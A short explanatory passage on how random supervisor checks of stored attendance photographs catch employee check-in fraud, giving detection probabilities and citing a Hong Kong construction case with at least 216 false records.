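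Random checks of stored pictures are effective when fraud is frequent. If a supervisor inspects 2% of check-ins and recognises every false one, an employee who cheats on 22 days in a month has a 36% chance of being caught. At 5%, the chance is 68%. The Hong Kong construction fraud involved at least 216 false records, so a 2% check would have had an almost 99% chance of finding at least one. But the reviewer would have needed photographs from outside the attendance system, because the stored pictures already showed the foreman.
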